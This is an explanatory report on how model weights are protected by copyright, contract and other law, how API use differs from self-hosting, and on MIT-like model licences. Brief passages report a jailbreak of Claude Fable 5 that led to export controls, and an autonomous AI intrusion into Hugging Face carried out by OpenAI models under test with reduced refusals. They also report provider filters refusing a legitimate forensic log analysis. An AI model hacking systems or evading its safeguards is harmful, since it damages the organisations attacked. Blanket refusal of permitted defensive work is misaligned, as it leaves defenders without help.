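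The case was about whether the company Emotional Perception could patent its system. JUVE Patent's *Emotional Perception and 8 New Square reopen AI case at Supreme Court* notes that the judges were using "program for a computer" in its patent-law sense. A developer could still base a copyright argument on the case, because the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats computer programs as literary works. When a computer generates a work without a human author, the Act also, unusually, treats whoever arranged for the work to be created as its author. A company that planned and paid for a training run fits that description fairly well.

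The argument could fail if a judge gives "program" a narrower meaning in copyright law, or finds that the weights lack originality, which courts normally look for in a person's creative choices. The British government has also consulted on repealing the rule about computer-generated works. Even so, this route to copyright is more plausible than any available in the United States.

The closest thing to a ruling on weights themselves is a Chinese case. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, trained a model that turns selfies into cartoon characters, using pictures that artists drew for the purpose. A company called Yiruike then added a similar effect to its B612 app. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found that their architecture and the data in their convolutional layers (the layers that detect visual patterns) were nearly identical. Yiruike produced no evidence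 of substantial differences.

On 31 March 2025 the court ruled for Douyin under unfair competition law, not copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it, and Yiruike had used the architecture and parameters without permission. The court's vice-president later said the case filled a gap in the protection of AI (Cao, 2026, *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation*).

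Unfair competition law is useful to a developer because it doesn't require an agreement with the copier. But a company that publishes weights under the MIT licence has invited others to take its model, which Douyin had not done. A Chinese court might object if a competitor removed the notices and presented such a model as its own work, but the Douyin judgment doesn't settle that question. It also gives DeepSeek or Z.ai no rights against a copier in California.

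### Contract

If copyright does not protect the weights, a developer can try to enforce the licence as a contract, but a contract requires agreement. On the official download pages for Meta's Llama models and Stability AI's image models, users click to accept the terms, and American courts usually treat that as agreement. Courts are less likely to enforce terms that are only available through a link, unless the user had notice of them. A licence file in a folder of weights is more like those linked terms. The MIT licence is particularly weak as a contract because its text contains no promise by the user.

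Even a well-drafted contract binds only the people who enter into it. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy hasn't agreed to anything, so the developer can at most sue the person who uploaded it.

In the United States, a claim under a valid contract may also fail because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a contractual ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, affects only its parties. The federal appeals court in New York applied preemption more broadly in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius published song lyrics that it didn't own, and its terms of service prohibited copying them. The court held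 that copyright law preempted Genius's contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) concerned the scraping of public posts from the social network X. A federal judge in California objected that standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users would create a "private copyright system" that competed with the one Congress had enacted.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst under this reasoning. Bans on harmful uses have a better chance because they serve a purpose other than controlling copies. Henderson and Lemley think the law should refuse to enforce the anti-competitive terms, which may influence their forecast, but they accept that some terms could be enforceable against users who actually agreed to them.

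Preemption applies to material within copyright's general subject matter, which can include things that copyright doesn't protect, such as the facts in a book. One appeals court has held that bare ideas fall outside that subject matter, so state law can protect them. Henderson and Lemley consider the decision wrong, but they concede that no court has directly addressed works produced by machines. If weights are a procedure and not any kind of literary work, a developer could argue that copyright law doesn't preempt its contracts.

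European law is more favourable to contract claims. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a price-comparison site that had accepted Ryanair's terms by ticking a box. It held that where neither copyright nor the special database right protects a database, the EU's database rules don't prevent the owner from restricting its use by contract. National contract law then decides whether the terms are valid. The UK also has no equivalent of American preemption. A developer with a record of a company in Paris or London clicking to accept the licence is therefore probably in a better position to enforce it than one suing in New York.

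### The database right, trade secrets and patents

EU law gives a separate right to those who invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The right lasts 15 years, doesn't depend on creativity, and allows the owner to stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that this right could cover weights because a weights file is a collection of numbers, software can find any one of them, and the Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map.

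The database right covers only collections of independent items that keep their value when separated, but a single weight is worthless to almost everyone. The investment must also go into collecting existing material rather than creating it, and training seems to create the weights. The post's answer is that training reorganises information already in the data. This is ingenious, but it would mean that many other computed results also count as databases.

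If a court did accept the argument, the developer could enforce licence conditions against people who had never agreed to them. Even a fine-tuned model would require the developer's permission if it kept a substantial part of the original weights. But the right belongs only to makers based in the EU. Mistral, a French developer, could try to claim it, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta could not. The UK has kept its own version for makers based there, and the United States has no such right.

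Trade secrecy protects a closed model's weights for as long as the developer keeps them confidential. Publishing the weights ends that protection, and taking them down later doesn't restore it, but anything the developer held back, such as the training data or training code, can remain secret. Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, so people may study published weights to work out how the developer made them. Henderson and Lemley argue that American computer-misuse law doesn't protect published weights either, because altering a file that the developer handed over isn't hacking.

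Patents bind even people who never accepted the licence, and publication doesn't end them. But a patent protects an invention, and the developer must apply for it in each country rather than getting it automatically by training a model. According to Cascarini (2026), in *UK Supreme Court broadens the circumstances in which computer programs*, the court's ruling lowered the first hurdle for AI inventions. A developer who held a patent on something essential to running its model could attach enforceable conditions to the model's use. Patents are also the main remaining worry for users of MIT-licensed models, because the licence doesn't mention them.

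### Who loses if anyone may copy the weights

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and GLM-5.3 under its own terms. Suppose a company gets both models from a mirror site that has deleted the licence files, and the company never accepts any terms.

If copyright protects the weights, the company can use GLM-5.2 freely, because the MIT permission extends to anyone who obtains a copy, but it must include the MIT notices when it passes copies on. With GLM-5.3, it must stay within Z.ai's terms or risk an infringement suit. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the company can use both models as it likes. It doesn't have to include the notices with GLM-5.2, and Z.ai can't enforce its restrictions on GLM-5.3 against the company.

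An American court would probably reach the second result. If the company had clicked to accept Z.ai's terms, the outcome might depend on whether the case was heard in Chicago or New York. In the EU, copyright protection also looks unlikely, and Z.ai's location rules out the database right, but clicking to accept the terms would carry more weight than in the US. The outcome is hardest to predict in the UK, where Z.ai has its best chance of restricting a company that never agreed to its terms.

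The company's position on GLM-5.2 hardly varies between the three, because either it has permission or it doesn't need any. A European developer's database right could cause some doubt, since the MIT text doesn't name it, but a court would probably read permission to deal in the material "without restriction" as covering that right.

Chae and colleagues counted licences among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Apache 2.0 or MIT covered 286 of them, so the copyright question matters little for more than half of the list. It matters much more to the developers of another 89 models, which had custom licences that included rules on acceptable use.

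Developers have been reluctant to test this question in court. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms. Many organisations treat weights as copyrightable and accept the risk of being wrong, according to *Legal Status of AI/ML model weights* in The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers.

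The company in the earlier example fine-tunes GLM-5.2 and ships the result to law firms under closed terms. Like GLM-5.2's developer, it probably has no copyright in its weights, but it can hold its clients to their contracts. If it also requires them to keep the file confidential, it can claim the weights as a trade secret and may have a case against a competitor who knowingly takes a leaked copy. Once the file is circulating publicly, the company is unlikely to regain control of it.

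## How does holding the weights differ from using a model through an API?

A developer that keeps its weights private hardly needs copyright to control how people use them, because every request passes through computers it controls and it can stop answering. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep running it even if Z.ai objects or closes down.

### What happens to a request

Suppose the company that sells software to law firms is choosing between running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and using a closed model through an API. A law firm uploads a contract and asks for a summary.

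With the closed model, the company sends the contract to the developer, whose computers need readable text to process it. The developer can filter the request before the model answers and the answer before the customer gets it, and can keep records of both. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

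When the company runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the contract stays there, and Z.ai doesn't find out about the law firm. *Unlocking the Weights*, a briefing for businesses from the law firm Cooley, treats this as a main advantage of open-weight models for anyone with sensitive or regulated data. But the company also has to secure the servers, control who uses them, watch for misuse and comply with privacy law, and an API provider would have handled part of that work.

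The developer of a closed model can also update or retire it whether customers want the change or not. An update that fixes a fault reaches every customer at once, but a change is a nuisance for a company that has spent weeks testing one version on legal documents. Weights on the company's own disk, including any faults, stay the same until somebody there replaces them. Z.ai can publish a corrected version but can't install it on anyone's machine, and the correction may come with a new licence, as GLM-5.3 did. A company that holds the weights must also patch the software that runs the model.

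### The cost of running Kimi K3

An API customer pays for what it uses, while a company that runs its own model needs enough hardware before it can answer the first request. Kimi K3 is an extreme example. AMD (2026), which makes graphics processors, measured the model's files at about 1.56 terabytes. That averages more than 4 bits per weight because Moonshot stores some weights at 16 bits and the compressed weights need extra scaling numbers.

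The server has to keep all of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in its processors' fast memory, even though the model uses only about 103 billion of them for each token. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights called experts. The model selects only 16 of them for each token, but the next token may need different ones.

AMD ran the model on one server with eight of its MI355X processors, which have 288 GiB of memory each (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). The weights take up 191 GiB on each processor. One conversation of a million tokens, the longest the model can handle, would take up about 14 GiB more. That leaves room for at most five or six more conversations of that length, although shorter ones need much less memory.

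AMD's test on 1,319 school-level maths problems showed that the model fits and works, but AMD made no claims about speed. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for serving real users, which would mean at least eight such servers.

Featherless, another hosting company, estimates that the hardware for Kimi K3 costs about $740,000. It has a reason to quote a high figure, since it sells hosting as an alternative to buying. Spread over three years, the hardware would cost about $20,600 a month before electricity and staff. A company with a smaller monthly API bill would need a reason other than savings to buy it, such as privacy.

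Smaller models are much easier to run. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to the news site Forkast, so at 4 bits per weight it would need about 372 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of what Kimi K3 needs.

### What API customers agree to

An API customer has a contract with the developer, usually a long one. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are typical of the leading companies' terms. ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents, found the 17 June 2025 version still in force in October 2026. OpenAI's Services Agreement had similar rules in its May 2025 version, which the company revised that December.

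Anthropic and OpenAI both try to stop customers from using their models to compete with them. Anthropic's customers may not use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's customers may not, with a defined exception, use outputs to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". OpenAI's rule is narrower because it covers only competing models. Anthropic's rule could worry a company that sells a legal assistant, although the contract expressly lets customers build products on the service. That company can train a small model on GLM-5.2's answers without asking permission, but it could lose its Anthropic account if it did the same with Claude's answers.

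The contracts also allow monitoring. Anthropic can require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". OpenAI may use what customers send and receive to "enforce the OpenAI Policies, and prevent abuse". Under these terms, Anthropic may not train its models on business customers' content, and OpenAI may do so only if the customer explicitly agrees.

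Anthropic may suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking the rules, the service is under attack, or serving the customer has become illegal or materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI may suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if it needs to deal with a security emergency. It may do so "without prior notice" where reasonably necessary.

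In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools, and an Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had broken the terms of service by using Anthropic's coding tools.

Customers who follow the rules can still lose a service or see it change. Anthropic can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. In the May 2025 edition of its terms, OpenAI promised to tell customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave, but no right to keep the old version.

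The MIT licence has no such terms. Z.ai has no account to suspend and no right to ask who is using GLM-5.2 or for what. This freedom comes from the licence as well as from having the files. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, customers who install OpenAI software on their own machines may not modify it or pass it on, and must delete it when the contract ends.

### Indemnities

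Unlike the MIT licence, the API contracts also include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's legal losses. Suppose a publisher sues the company because a draft contract from its software closely copies a form in one of the publisher's books. If the company was a paying Anthropic customer, Anthropic would defend the case and pay any judgment. The indemnity covers claims that outputs infringe intellectual property and claims about Anthropic's training data. OpenAI makes a similar promise about its services and their outputs.

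These promises are worth more than most terms in the contracts because the usual limit on liability doesn't apply to them. For most other claims, each company caps its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

However, Anthropic won't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's inputs, changes the customer made to the output, or combining the output with other technology. It also excludes patented inventions in outputs, trademark claims, and uses that the customer should have known were infringing. The customer must report the claim promptly and let Anthropic run the defence.

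OpenAI's list overlaps with Anthropic's, but OpenAI's indemnity for outputs also doesn't apply if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Nor does it apply where the output was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products from elsewhere. Read literally, that would exclude much of what businesses do with AI, since the software company puts the model's text into its own product and lawyers then edit it. Anthropic's wording is safer for customers because its exclusion extends only as far as the change or combination caused the claim.

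Neither indemnity covers an answer that is merely wrong. If the summary omits a termination clause and the law firm's client loses money, both contracts make the customer responsible for checking the summary. The customer gives an indemnity in return, which under OpenAI's May 2025 terms extends to claims related to the customer's own applications.

If the company builds on GLM-5.2, it pays its own legal costs. MIT, Apache 2.0 and Kimi's modified MIT licence typically "disclaim everything", as Reed Smith, another law firm, put it in July 2026. Reed Smith adds that the developer of a closed model can keep improving the filters that stop it from reproducing copyrighted text. Someone who runs open weights has only the filters that came with them, and fine-tuning may accidentally weaken those. Reed Smith concludes that closed models usually carry less copyright risk for the businesses that use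 them. That seems right for a customer who uses the outputs largely unchanged, but less certain for one who builds them into something else.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department placing export controls on its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos*, reported that the company disabled both models for everyone late that evening.

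Anthropic did this because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, explains that people sign up for such a service with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality. An internet address gives only a rough location, which users can disguise, and it can't distinguish a foreign engineer in San Francisco from an American one. The institute calls compliance "completely impossible", which is a slight overstatement because Anthropic's contract lets it verify business customers' identities. But the company could hardly have checked hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

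The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The technique essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen it used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

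In late June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The restored Fable 5 would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

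Customers lost access to Anthropic's newest models, but its other models kept working. Customers whose products needed Fable 5 had to wait, and they had no claim for their losses because the contract lets Anthropic suspend access whenever providing it becomes illegal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

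A government could not have switched off GLM-5.2 in the same way by sending a letter to Z.ai, because it would have had to act against everyone who had a copy. This protects users from an arbitrary order, but it would also hinder a justified one if a model turned out to be as dangerous as the officials feared. Whether export law covers published weights is a separate question.

### Hugging Face and the blocked logs

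In July 2026 an intruder broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a server that processes uploads. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack, and Hugging Face had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events.

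Its security team first tried to have leading AI models read the log through commercial APIs. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. A command that breaks into a server looks the same whether someone is investigating an attack or planning one, so the filters couldn't distinguish the team from attackers. The news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models the team tried as Claude Opus and Fable.

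The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With the model's help, it reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys, all in hours where it would normally have needed days. None of the intruder's data left the building, and neither did the credentials in the log. Running the model itself removed the provider's filters from the process, though not any refusals that Z.ai had trained into the weights. (People can remove those too.)

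On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with their refusals reduced. It later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models for security work. The developer of a closed model can therefore fix this kind of refusal, but the developer decides whether to do so, and approval may come after the emergency. Approval also doesn't help a victim that can't let the evidence leave its own systems.

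Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial services. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) concludes more broadly that American companies have good reasons to use Chinese open-weight models and that the US government shouldn't ban them outright. The incident supports him on security work. But most victims of an intrusion aren't AI companies like Hugging Face, with the staff and hardware to run a model of this size at short notice.

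### Open weights on someone else's servers

An organisation without that hardware can use an open-weight model through a third-party host, and the model's developer may not be involved. This can be much cheaper than using a closed model. Featherless advertises a dedicated GLM-5.2 service on four processors for $7,592 a month and says the same work would have cost about $150,000 a month with Claude Opus. Featherless sells the service, and its comparison assumes that GLM-5.2 does the work as well as Claude Opus.

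The host has many of the powers that the developer of a closed model would have. It receives the prompts, can put filters in front of the model, and decides which version to run and at what precision. If Hugging Face had used a host, it would have had to send its log to another company. Hosts may offer security guarantees and support that don't come with a downloaded file, as Cooley notes, but their customers have another supplier and contract to check.

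An API provider's contract can forbid things that the MIT licence allows. Databricks, a data company, offers Kimi models under terms that forbid customers from using the models or their outputs to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" anything that competes with Kimi. Customers also may not remove notices from the models or the accompanying documents. If Databricks "reasonably suspects" a breach, it can suspend or end access immediately.

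The MIT licence, which Moonshot adapted for Kimi, does not ban competing, but customers who only send requests to a hosted model are bound by the host's contract, which may contain such a ban. Henderson and Lemley expect American courts to be reluctant to enforce these bans, but a host such as Databricks could still cut off a customer without going to court.

A customer who dislikes these terms can change hosts, or download the weights and comply only with the developer's licence. Outputs it already got from Databricks remain subject to the contract under which it got them. Few customers can afford to run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so the choice of host often determines what they may do.

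### Who controls what

The last column assumes a plain MIT licence.

| | Closed model through its developer's API | Open-weight model through a third-party host | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting hardware | developer | host | user |
| Access to prompts and answers | developer, within its contract | host, within its contract | user |
| Changing or retiring the model | developer | host, but the user can look for another | user |
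| Refusing requests | developer, through training and filters | model's developer through training, host through filters | model's developer through training, unless the user changes the weights |
| Suspending a user | developer | host | nobody |
| Fixing faults | developer, for everyone at once | host for its own systems; new weights usually come from the model's developer | user, who can also install new weights from the developer |
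| Forbidding the training of competing models | developer, by contract | host, if its contract does so | nobody |
| Paying if an output infringes someone's rights | developer, with exclusions | depends on the host's contract | user |
| Withdrawing the model on a government's order | developer, for everyone at once | host, for its own customers | each user separately |

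## Which licences resemble MIT but add conditions, and can the conditions be enforced?

A developer that releases a model under the plain MIT licence can't charge the companies that host it or forbid anyone to use it for weapons work. Some developers want to keep some of that control when they publish weights, so they add conditions to the MIT text. These may be commercial, such as a revenue limit or a duty to display the model's name, or they may forbid particular uses.

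Custom licence terms were common before 2025 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*). Meta's Llama and one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, for example, had their own licences. After DeepSeek switched to MIT for R1, many other Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0. The near-MIT licences of the past eighteen months are partly a return to custom terms by companies whose models have become worth charging for.

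### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a "Modified MIT License". *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the public licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, reproduces the text, which is the MIT licence with one sentence added. Under that sentence, a commercial product that uses K2, or a model derived from it, must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 on its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The other terms are MIT's, so even Moonshot's competitors may use the model for free.

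The thresholds apply to the product rather than the company, so a large bank with a small chatbot does not have to meet the requirement. The extra sentence comes after the warranty disclaimer, outside MIT's list of conditions, and phrases the requirement as a duty ("you shall"). A company that ignored it could argue that it had broken a promise rather than a condition of the permission, which would leave Moonshot with a weaker claim.

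Moonshot used the same sentence for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, changing only the name to display. In *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes a bigger change in July, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. The company stopped calling its licence "modified MIT", and it refers to K3 as "open weight", not "open source".

The licence file in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository opens with a grant much like MIT's. The licence defines "Software" to include weights, parameters and training code, which removes the doubt about whether an MIT-style grant covers weights. Moonshot put the added terms in a numbered list of conditions, so they are harder to dismiss as mere promises.

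The main new condition applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, either itself or through an affiliate. If the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative "for any commercial purpose". Model as a Service means giving other people access to the model in a way that lets them control its inputs, parameters or training data, as an ordinary API does. The definition excludes products that build the model into particular features, and services that only relay requests to someone else's copy.

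The revenue doesn't have to come from K3. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) points out that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from selling model access is exempt from the condition, while a large cloud company may be subject to it from its first day of offering K3. Read literally, the condition also covers companies that host only other models, so a cloud company that wants K3 only for a feature in its email program would need Moonshot's agreement. A host whose revenue once passed $20 million but has since fallen below that might also need it, because the text refers to "any" 12 months. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large group can't avoid the condition by hosting K3 through a small subsidiary.

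K3's licence keeps the display duty, with the same thresholds as K2's. The two $20 million figures are easy to confuse, but one is a single product's monthly revenue and the other is a corporate group's annual revenue.

Internal use is exempt from both conditions, but only if it doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. The exemption therefore doesn't cover a large company that sends clients reports generated with K3. A second exemption covers people who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". A popular app can therefore avoid displaying the name by renting K3 from a partner instead of running it, which gives hosts a reason to become partners.

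### Devstral 2 and MiniMax M2.7

Mistral released Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion weights, in December 2025 under its *Modified MIT License* (2025). The licence grants the usual MIT permissions, but none of them to anyone whose company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. Such companies can use the model on Mistral's own service or ask for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse.

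The K2 licence requires large companies to display a name, but Devstral 2's licence gives them no rights at all, even to test the model internally or use it for research. Because the limit also applies to a user's employer, a programmer at a large company has no permission to try Devstral 2 at home, and neither, on a literal reading, does a professor at a rich university. The limit is based only on the previous month's revenue, so a toy shop that takes $25 million in December and $10 million in January would lose its rights in January and regain them in February.

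The limit extends to derivatives, including those that third parties make. If a hobbyist fine-tunes Devstral 2 and republishes it under Apache 2.0, large companies still have no rights to it. (The sentence about derivatives refers to a "restriction in (b)", although the restriction is numbered 2. A court would probably overlook the slip.)

Mistral AI's *Introducing* (2025) describes both Devstral 2 and a smaller version as "open-source and permissively licensed". This is accurate for the smaller model, which is under Apache 2.0, but Devstral 2 is not open-source or permissively licensed in any normal sense of either term.

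The Chinese company MiniMax went further in 2026. It had first labelled its M2 model "mit" on Hugging Face and later changed the label to "modified-mit", as the edit history in its *Update LICENSE* shows. For M2.7, it restricted the MIT permissions to non-commercial purposes. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* requires commercial users of any size to get MiniMax's prior written authorisation and to display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". An appendix bans some uses altogether, including support for "any military purpose".

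The licence doesn't clearly separate personal from commercial use. It expressly permits personal use, including running the model at home for coding and developing applications. But it defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". A freelancer who uses the model at home to write a paid app seems to fall under both.

Users complained on the model's Hugging Face page. Ryan Lee of MiniMax answered that personal use was free with "no strings attached" and that businesses wouldn't necessarily have to pay. He agreed that "modified MIT" had been a poor name for the licence and said it had been removed. Commenters replied that the written text mattered more than one employee's assurances, and correctly pointed out that personal users did have obligations, since the appendix and the notice condition applied to them too. The licence restricts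 what people do with the model and doesn't claim any rights over its outputs, so one commenter went too far in fearing that a hobbyist's bug fix written with M2.7 would make Linux unlawful for companies to use.

For its next model, M3, MiniMax replaced the ban on commercial use with a revenue threshold of $20 million, according to Huxiu.

Z.ai's terms for GLM-5.3 are much closer to MIT. The technology company noze explains in *GLM-5.3* that they copy K3's idea of a condition for hosts but set the threshold at $10 billion in annual revenue. Hosts above that level must pass a security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review involves. For everyone else, noze says, the licence works like MIT in practice.

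### Why developers add conditions

Training a leading model costs a great deal, but under the MIT licence a host can download the weights, sell access to the model and keep all the revenue. The newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects) sees this as the reason for K3's condition on hosts. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, and the company became known abroad by publishing weights. When K3 was released, Moonshot had too few processors to meet demand and had to stop accepting new customers for a while. It needs other companies to host the model, and the licence gives it a way to ask them for a share of the revenue.

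Moonshot was asking the three American cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report of 26 August in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, that would be up to $4.50. Reuters's sources called the talks early and uncertain. The two sides still had to agree on how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot would receive, and how to audit the number of tokens sold. Goldman Sachs had already called the idea "paid weights", as reported by Dina (2026) in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*.

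Some hosts earn too little to reach the thresholds. Interconnected calls $20 million a year "comically low" and argues that nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. But Huxiu puts the 2025 revenue of SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, at about $7.7 million. Both can be right because American hosts are much bigger. Small hosts fall below the thresholds, but few of them can afford the hardware to run a model like K3.

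MiniMax gave a different reason. In a passage that a commenter quoted on Hugging Face, the company complained that some hosts quantised its models too heavily or even swapped in another model, and that customers then blamed MiniMax for the poor answers. Several commenters replied that trademark law would deal with this better, since MiniMax could let anyone host the model but allow only those who met its quality standards to use its name. This is a good objection, because a ban on all commercial use also excludes careful hosts and companies that never offer the model to anyone else.

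Other developers have tried to earn more without changing the licence. DeepSeek kept V4-Pro under MIT and raised its API price at peak hours by 350%, according to Huxiu. Any host may undercut that price, so the strategy works only if DeepSeek can run the model more cheaply than others. Alibaba restricts only its largest Qwen3.8 model, so it can charge for that one while using the small one to attract developers to the family.

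Conditions also create a legal risk for the developer. A US host can download MIT-licensed weights without dealing with the Chinese company that made them. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit such downloads, because they may count as exempt transfers of information. A revenue-sharing contract, however, is clearly a transaction, and the government has several ways to block transactions with foreign companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. If he did, large American hosts couldn't lawfully sign the agreement that K3's licence requires, but they could probably keep offering GLM-5.2.

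### Three firms compared

Suppose three firms want to download a model and run it themselves. A start-up earns $5 million a year from a specialised assistant. A hosting company earns $50 million a year, or about $4.2 million a month, by selling access to many models. A consumer company earns $25 million a month from one app with 30 million users and doesn't sell model access to developers.

| | Start-up, $5 million a year | Host, $50 million a year | Consumer app, $25 million a month |
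|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MIT | any use | any use | any use |
| Kimi K2 | any use | any use | any use, but must display "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 | any use | needs Moonshot's agreement before commercial use | any use, but must display "Kimi K3" |
| Devstral 2 | any use | any use | no rights without a commercial licence |

All three must pass on the notices if they give out copies. The start-up has the same freedom under all four licences. Under K3's licence, it would keep that freedom even if it became a host, until its revenue passed $20 million a year.

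The K3 and Devstral 2 licences have opposite effects on the other two firms. Under K3, the host has to negotiate although it is much smaller than the consumer company. It could avoid this by relaying its customers' requests to a host that has already signed. The consumer company only has to display a name, and it can avoid this by renting K3 from a certified partner. But if it opened an API that gave outside developers control over the model's inputs, it would become a host, and with $300 million in annual revenue it would need an agreement immediately.

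Devstral 2's licence doesn't mention hosting. The $50 million host is under the monthly limit, so it can sell access to the model, apparently even to the consumer company. The consumer company would receive the model's answers but no copy of the weights, so it wouldn't be using any rights under the licence. Mistral presumably didn't intend this, since it directs large companies to its own paid service, but the licence doesn't prevent it.

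MiniMax M2.7 would be the simplest case. All three firms would have to ask for permission.

### Restrictions on use

Other conditions limit how people may use a model. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are the best-known public licences with such limits. BigScience, an international research project, published one for its BLOOM language model in 2022, along with a reusable version called OpenRAIL-M. These licences allow people to use, change and share the model, commercially or not, but forbid a list of uses. Anyone who passes the model on must require recipients to follow the same restrictions.

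Meta's Llama licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy, so breaking the policy means breaking the licence. Other developers publish a policy separately. Google mentions its prohibited use policy for Gemma in the model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany the models. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the model cards or licences.

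No licence with a list of forbidden uses can meet the Open Source Definition, the OSI's standard for software. Its sixth point is "No discrimination against fields of endeavor". For example, the OSI says a licence may not forbid using a program in a business or for genetic research. One reason for the rule is that programmers build software from hundreds of parts by different authors. If each author banned different uses, the finished product would be subject to all the bans, and someone would have to work out whether, say, a weather forecast for an air force was a "military purpose". Authors also disagree about which uses are wrong. Under the definition, they leave those questions to the law, which binds everyone whatever licence they hold.

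The rule also creates practical conflicts. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, forbids people to add restrictions when they pass software on. A programmer therefore can't combine GPL code with material under a RAIL and distribute the result without breaking one of the licences.

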